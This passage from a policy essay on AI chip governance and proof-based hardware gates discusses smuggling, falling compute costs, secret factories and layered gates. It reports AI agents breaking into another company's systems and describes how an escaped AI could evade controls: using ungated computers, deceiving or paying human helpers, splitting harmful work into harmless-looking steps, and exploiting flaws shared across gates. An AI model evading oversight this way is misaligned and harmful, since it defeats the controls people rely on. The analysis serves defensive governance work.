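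Governments could also buy the old chips back. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next generation outside China. The older chips cost about $25,000 each, and Epoch AI prices the newer ones at roughly $33,000 to $42,000. Refunding the original prices would cost $200 billion to $225 billion. Used chips should be cheaper, but owners who rely on them would also want compensation for lost business. Registration costs far less, so a buy-back makes most sense for chips that inspectors can't easily visit.

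### Smuggling

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took at least 450,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 6% of the seven million Nvidia chips just mentioned, or about the number in one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who studied chip tracking, told Tavenner why smuggling is hard to stop. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but the known total is only a minimum. If half of all smuggling is still hidden, the true total is twice the known one, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that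 $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips.

Feldgoise doesn't expect enforcement to stop all smuggling and describes the goal as breaking up large rings, which suits AI chips better than synthesizers.

A gate would help more than a location check, which only reports that a chip has moved. Aarne and Petrie point out that the gate would still block forbidden work on a smuggled chip, wherever it ended up. They worry more about governments that let some of their own chips "go missing" and install them in a secret data centre. A government's claim to have lost chips is believable only if chips are often lost for innocent reasons, so better record-keeping would make the claim less believable. The chips could also need regular licences, which the issuer would stop renewing for any chip reported missing.

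### Getting by with less computing

Gates on large clusters are useful only while dangerous work needs a large cluster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, which compounds to about 169-fold over two years. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

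Suppose a task run on gated hardware can cost up to 10,000 times as much as one run on an ungated machine. The tasks that only gated hardware can run then span four factors of ten in cost. A 169-fold fall in cost over two years covers 2.2 of those factors (log₁₀ 169 ≈ 2.2), so only the most expensive 1.8, or 44% of the original range, still need gated hardware. At the same rate, none of the range needs it after about three years and seven months. Counting each factor of ten as an equal share of capability is a convention, but it lets us compare different estimates of the fall in cost.

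| Estimate | Fall in one year | Fall in two years | Share that still needs gated hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 169-fold | 44% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 25- to 100-fold | 65% to 50% |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 4.3-fold | 84% |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | None | 100% |

The second row comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which also studied benchmark prices. The last two come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu found that the price of each token, the fragment of text that companies charge for, fell, but newer models use so many more tokens that the price of a finished piece of work was no longer falling.

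Roodman and Bye measured what it costs a customer to run a finished model on tests of mathematics, science and games. Their figure excludes the cost of training a model and of long projects with no answer key. They suggest that part of the fall in price doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, because companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Costs also fall more slowly as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At that slower rate, a capability already two years old would get about 22 times cheaper in the next two years, not 169 times.

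Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help whoever owns the large clusters. These leaders stay ahead and can use their stronger AI to defend everyone against weaker systems, so an agreement needs to control only the most advanced models, and governments can renegotiate its thresholds as technology changes. This is a good answer where defence can keep pace with attack, but a poor one for engineered viruses, because people would still need to be vaccinated however good the defenders' AI is.

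Even in software, defenders can be too slow. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Fixes for the flaws already existed but had not yet reached users. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

Anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3 and run the model on their own equipment. A gate in the developer's data centre cannot affect a copy that runs elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

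Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards from gates. Recalling existing cards would be impractical, and a company or government that bought enough of them for a large cluster would be conspicuous. They expect criminals with a few such cards to pose little threat, because the weights of powerful models would stay on protected chips. That depends on developers keeping the weights secret, so an agreement about chips would also need a rule about which models companies may publish. The agreement couldn't retrieve models that people have already downloaded.

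### Secret factories

Advanced AI chips would be hard to make in secret today. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete supply chain for them. ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines also cost well over $100 million each. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, and inspecting both at random. Intelligence agencies would look for unexplained buildings in satellite images and for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changed. Such agencies have found undeclared nuclear sites, including a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

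A factory using older methods would be easier to hide, but its chips would need more electricity for the same work. The 15 million H100-equivalents require over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), or about 670 watts each. A data centre uses roughly twice the power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 13 megawatts. Home-made chips a tenth as efficient would need 130 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. An industrial site could conceal 13 megawatts more easily than 130, so for now inspectors should worry more about diverted chips than about secret factories.

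In the replies to Dickson's critique, one participant raised the more distant possibility that an AI that wanted to take over could ignore the protected infrastructure and build its own, underground or away from Earth, using robots that make more robots. Omohundro called the problem potentially huge. Omohundro envisions a stable end state that requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and thinks the period before that infrastructure exists is the most dangerous. One proposed remedy is a network of sensors that rival countries might accept because it would provably report only certain activities. Omohundro added that the dynamics of such an arrangement were not yet clear.

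Self-copying factories would need far better robots than anyone has, but an AI that escapes its developer can use ungated computers that already exist, much as OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Omohundro's admission matters whether or not such robots are feasible. If the full guarantee requires every AI to be inside the system, provable contracts can only reduce the risk until then, and people should compare them with other ways of reducing it.

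### People and harmless-looking steps

A gate on a machine doesn't restrict what people do by hand. An AI that can't get a command past the gate may be able to persuade, pay or deceive someone with the right skills and access. Omohundro's reasons for rejecting human approval apply equally to laboratory technicians, drivers and couriers. Some people need little persuading. Factory workers, for example, already bypass machine guards to save time. Others may not know what they are contributing to, because each sees only one ordinary task.

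Machines have the same blind spot. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people used to avoid the reports by making several smaller deposits. Each deposit was within the limit, so in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime. Suppose each gate *i* enforces a rule *C*ᵢ on its own machine's history *h*ᵢ. Even if all the rules hold, a harmful combination *H*(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) may still occur, because

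*C*₁(*h*₁) ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ(*h*ₙ)

doesn't imply that *H* is false. The gates can prevent the combination only if they share records, as AI chips would do by passing on their counts of operations. Sharing costs privacy, and somebody still has to define *H*.

Another participant in the discussion under Dickson's critique thought this would defeat formal methods. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that no series of its ordinary requests will trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database is far harder, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact. Omohundro's approach is to protect the database too, by proving that it can withstand any request. This works for software whose owners cooperate, but it can't keep technicians from being deceived.

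### Gates at several points

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer to all these routes is to put gates at many points, as in their virus scenario. Suppose an attack has to get past four gates, each of which fails to stop 30% of attempts. If they fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

Now suppose instead that 10% of attempts exploit a flaw that all the gates share, such as a bug in a common checker, and that each gate still misses 30% overall. Each gate then misses 22% of the other attempts, and an attempt gets past *n* gates with probability

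0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22ⁿ.

| Number of gates | Success rate if failures are independent | Success rate with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

When the gates share a flaw, going from four gates to eight adds almost no protection. Using a different checker or signing authority for each gate would help more. Aarne and Petrie apply this idea to making guarantee processors by sending finished chips to randomly chosen testing centres, so that someone who has corrupted a production line doesn't know which centre to corrupt as well.

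Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 56% chance of at least one success. Refused commands should therefore alert somebody, just as repeated wrong codes disable a nuclear weapon. If the 30% is instead the share of machines that have no gate, an attacker who can tell which machines those are will choose one every time, and the gates at that stage won't stop them.

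### Who would adopt first

Gates cost money, and the people most likely to misuse a machine are the least likely to install a gate on it. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie put the overhead at 5% of a chip's cost, or 10% if rival countries each supply their own version of the security parts. On a rack of 72 Nvidia accelerators, which sells for about $3 million, that would be $150,000 to $300,000. A company that paid this when its competitors didn't would be at a disadvantage, though the added cost would be small compared with the price of the chips.

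Some buyers would gain enough from protected chips to pay for them voluntarily. Aarne and Petrie expect early demand from countries to which the United States restricts chip exports for fear of smuggling, since customers there could get more chips if they could show how they were using them. An AI developer might also want to convince rivals or regulators that it had tested a new model properly. It could use protected chips for the tests alone, which would require far fewer chips than training did.

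*Worldview and Projects* predicts that most demand will come after a disaster, such as an AI attack that brings down a power grid, and advises having plans and small working demonstrations ready. In its optimistic scenario, groups would start using AI in 2025 to replace the world's software with proved versions, and vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. AI can now write such proofs, but the Firefox test shows that widely used software is still vulnerable. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents has not led to a requirement for proof gates.

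Partial coverage helps most when causing harm requires a lot of equipment. If gates and inspections miss only scattered groups of a few hundred chips, a secret training run becomes slow and hard to organise. Aarne and Petrie are more doubtful about fitting gates only in the data centres that train leading models, because a developer willing to break the rules openly could move the work to ordinary chips.

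A gate can also protect its owner. Even if no other laboratory had one, a gate on a laboratory's synthesizer would stop a hacker, or an AI that had taken over the laboratory's network, from using the machine to make a listed pathogen. This gives a careful laboratory a reason to buy one early. But a terrorist needs only one ungated synthesizer, so the public would gain much less until those machines became hard to find.
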